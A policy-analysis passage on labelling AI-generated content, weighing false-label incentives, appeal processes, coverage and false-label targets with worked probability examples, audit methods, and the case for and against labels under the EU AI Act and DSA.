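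Drafters also have to decide whether to tell readers that an unlabelled item may still be AI-made. This is true of every platform auditors have examined. But the German Instagram experiment found that labelling some posts raised trust in unlabelled posts by less than the labels justified. A blunt warning could therefore turn readers' mild caution into general doubt and make it easier for someone to dismiss a genuine video.

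A figure such as "We label about a third of the AI images we find in audits" would be better than a warning such as "labels may be incomplete", because it lets readers estimate how much to infer from a missing label. Text needs a different notice, because probably almost no AI-written text is labeled. "We cannot reliably label AI-written text" is accurate, and it stops readers from assuming that text is labeled as often as images are. The notice belongs beside the first few labels a user sees, since hardly anybody opens a help page.

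### When a label is wrong

Rules that punish only missing labels encourage false ones. Let p be the probability that an item is AI-made, F the cost to a platform or publisher of failing to label an AI item, and C the cost of wrongly labelling a human one. An organisation that wants to minimise its costs will add a label whenever

p × F > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (F + C). If a missing label costs nine times as much as a false one, the organisation will label anything with more than a 10% chance of being AI-made. Many of those labels will be wrong. The cost of a false label falls mainly on the author, so a rule has to give the organisation some reason to care about it.

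Article 50 gives providers one such reason, because it requires their marks and detectors to reliably distinguish AI content from other content. Anyone can complain to a regulator about a suspected breach of the AI Act. But a platform that misreads a genuine photograph's metadata does not breach a provider's duty. Its users have to rely on the DSA, which gives them a general right to complain to a platform about decisions that restrict their posts.

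A label is often the mildest consequence of a wrong classification. Sekwenz examined the EU database in which platforms report their moderation decisions and found about 153 million entries filed under synthetic media by late April 2026. Of these, some 130 million recorded a removal, 19 million a demotion and 1.4 million a label. Platforms may have removed many of these posts for other reasons, but an appeals process that dealt only with labels would not cover the most serious penalties.

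If a platform labels 33% of AI-made posts and wrongly labels 1% of human ones, then in a feed of 10,000 posts, 500 of them AI-made, it will label 165 AI posts and 95 human ones. If all 95 wrongly labelled authors appeal, along with a tenth of the people who posted labelled AI content, about 85% of the appeals will be justified. If half of the AI posters appeal, the share drops to about 54%. In either case, a platform that rejects most appeals is almost certainly rejecting honest authors.

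How an appeal works should depend on the evidence behind the label. When a label rests only on a detector's result, the platform could let the author remove it, as YouTube does, and penalise authors who do so dishonestly. When a label rests on a valid watermark or signed metadata, a bare denial deserves less weight, but the label may still give the wrong impression. For example, if a photo is labelled because the phone used AI to reduce noise, the platform should change or remove the notice without treating the metadata as false.

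Authors can seldom prove that they didn't use AI. Drafts, notes and original camera files help, but someone who wrote a post in one sitting may have none. The platform should therefore have to justify the label, and should lift any demotion while it decides. It should also show the author which signal triggered the label. Sekwenz likewise calls for accessible explanations, a way to correct errors and a chance for users to supply context.

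Speed matters as much as fairness in correcting labels. A photograph of a flood or a police shooting attracts most of its viewers within days, so a correction a month later helps the photographer's reputation but comes too late for most viewers. For posts about current events, a platform could mark the label "disputed by the author" while it reviews the dispute. People who post deceptive content would use this option too, which is a good reason to limit it to labels based on weak evidence.

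### Setting targets and checking them

In the feed of 10,000 posts, the platform applies 260 labels, of which 165, or about 63%, are correct. If its false-label rate were 5%, it would wrongly label 475 human posts, and only about 26% of its labels would be correct. It would then apply nearly three false labels for every correct one, despite being 95% accurate on human work.

A drafter can reverse the calculation and start from how often labels should be right. Let b be the share of posts that are AI-made, k the coverage and P the share of labels that should be correct. The false-label rate must then be no higher than

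k × b × (1 − P) / ((1 − b) × P)

The table shows the highest false-label rate that keeps labels right 90% of the time.

| Share of posts that are AI-made | Limit at 33% coverage | Limit at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

The limit on false labels should be stricter where AI content is rarer. A false-label rate of 0.5% may be fine for a site full of AI art but far too high for a local newspaper's photo archive.

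A missing label needs a separate target. It multiplies the odds that a post is AI-made by

(1 − coverage) / (1 − false-label rate)

At 33% coverage and a 1% false-label rate, a missing label multiplies the odds that a post is AI-made by about 0.68, so it cuts them by only a third. In the example feed, it lowers the chance from 5% to 3.4%. Cutting the odds tenfold requires about 90% coverage, whatever share of posts is AI-made. In the example feed, that would lower the chance to about 0.5%.

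Regulators need targets for both coverage and false labels, because a platform can easily meet either one alone. It can reach 100% coverage by labelling everything, or a false-label rate of zero by labelling nothing. Coverage should also have a separate target for content that could do harm. A platform could reach 90% overall by labelling every cartoon and still miss most fabricated war footage.

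The EU code does not set numbers like these. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, including content from other sources, and test how well marks survive cropping, paraphrasing, screenshots and deliberate attack. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own, so each can choose a test that suits its system. This makes the results hard to compare. The code also concerns the providers' marks and detectors, while most readers see the platforms' labels.

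Independent auditors could measure a platform's false-label rate by posting material that they know people made. For text, they could use writing from before 2020. For photographs, they would also need new pictures from current phones, since AI processing in the camera is one cause of false labels. If none of 1,500 such posts were falsely labeled, the auditors could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.2%. They would need a separate sample of that size for each group whose work might be falsely labeled more often, such as people writing in a second language.

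Measuring coverage takes fewer posts, since about 140 AI items are enough to estimate a rate near 90% to within five percentage points. Finding a fair sample is difficult because test uploads and searches of real feeds both tend to overstate coverage, as explained earlier. Publishing both figures is more honest than publishing only the higher one.

Publishing overall error rates would tell evaders little that they couldn't learn from a few test uploads, though platforms may object that it helps people evade detection. A more serious worry is that someone whose fake is correctly labelled will cite the error rate to claim that the label is a mistake. They can already claim this, and nobody can judge how likely it is to be true. A published false-label rate of 0.2% would make the claim much easier to weigh. Platforms should also publish appeal statistics, though these will miss wrongly labelled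 authors who gave up or never noticed the label.

A much smaller check is enough for a newsroom. Each month, an editor can pick 20 articles and compare each one's disclosure with the log of AI use and the author's account. This will show whether reporters understand the policy, though 20 articles are too few to give a precise error rate.

### The case for labelling despite its errors, and the case against

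The best argument for labels is that readers are bad at spotting AI-made content without them. In a feed where 5% of items are AI-made, a reader with the average skill that Kalashnikova and colleagues measured would be right about 7% of the time when they judged an item to be AI-made. A platform label that marked 33% of AI-made items and wrongly marked 1% of the others would be right 63% of the time. Labels also help people with poor eyesight or little experience of AI as much as they help experts.

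The comparison favors labels, because it takes readers' skill from text and platforms' coverage from deepfakes. Plain text carries almost no provenance signal for a platform to detect, so platforms can't reach the 63% there, and the argument holds only for pictures, video and audio. Critics can also fairly object that most readers care more about whether a claim is true than about who wrote it. That matters less for these media, since a fabricated photograph of a broken bridge is no evidence of damage.

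The best argument against labels is that honest creators who comply lose trust, while dishonest ones remove the marks and keep it. Readers also learn to look for a warning that the worst content will not carry. The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues gives this argument some support, since labels made participants slightly worse at judging claims overall. In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, "False" labels lowered belief more than AI labels did, so money spent on AI labeling might do more good if it paid for fact-checkers.

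Defenders of labels can answer that the labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues gave no information about accuracy, but that labels would do so in a feed where AI images mostly accompany hoaxes. Fact-checking is more effective per item than labeling but far slower, and the two methods can support each other. For example, fact-checkers exposed a fake picture of Robert De Niro partly through its watermark.

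Hidden marks do little harm to authors unless someone displays them as an accusation, so providers can apply them widely to images, audio and video. Visible labels affect reputations, so platforms should reserve them for realistic content that could mislead, and attach them only when the evidence is strong. The EU's rules already work roughly this way for pictures, but they lack a limit on false labels and a clear remedy for people whose work is wrongly labeled.

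For text, the case against labels is stronger. Ordinary editing weakens watermarks, detectors wrongly flag some groups more than others, and readers cannot check the result. A law or policy would do better to require that an identifiable person has checked a published text and will correct any errors. Readers can use that information whether a reporter or a machine wrote the first draft.
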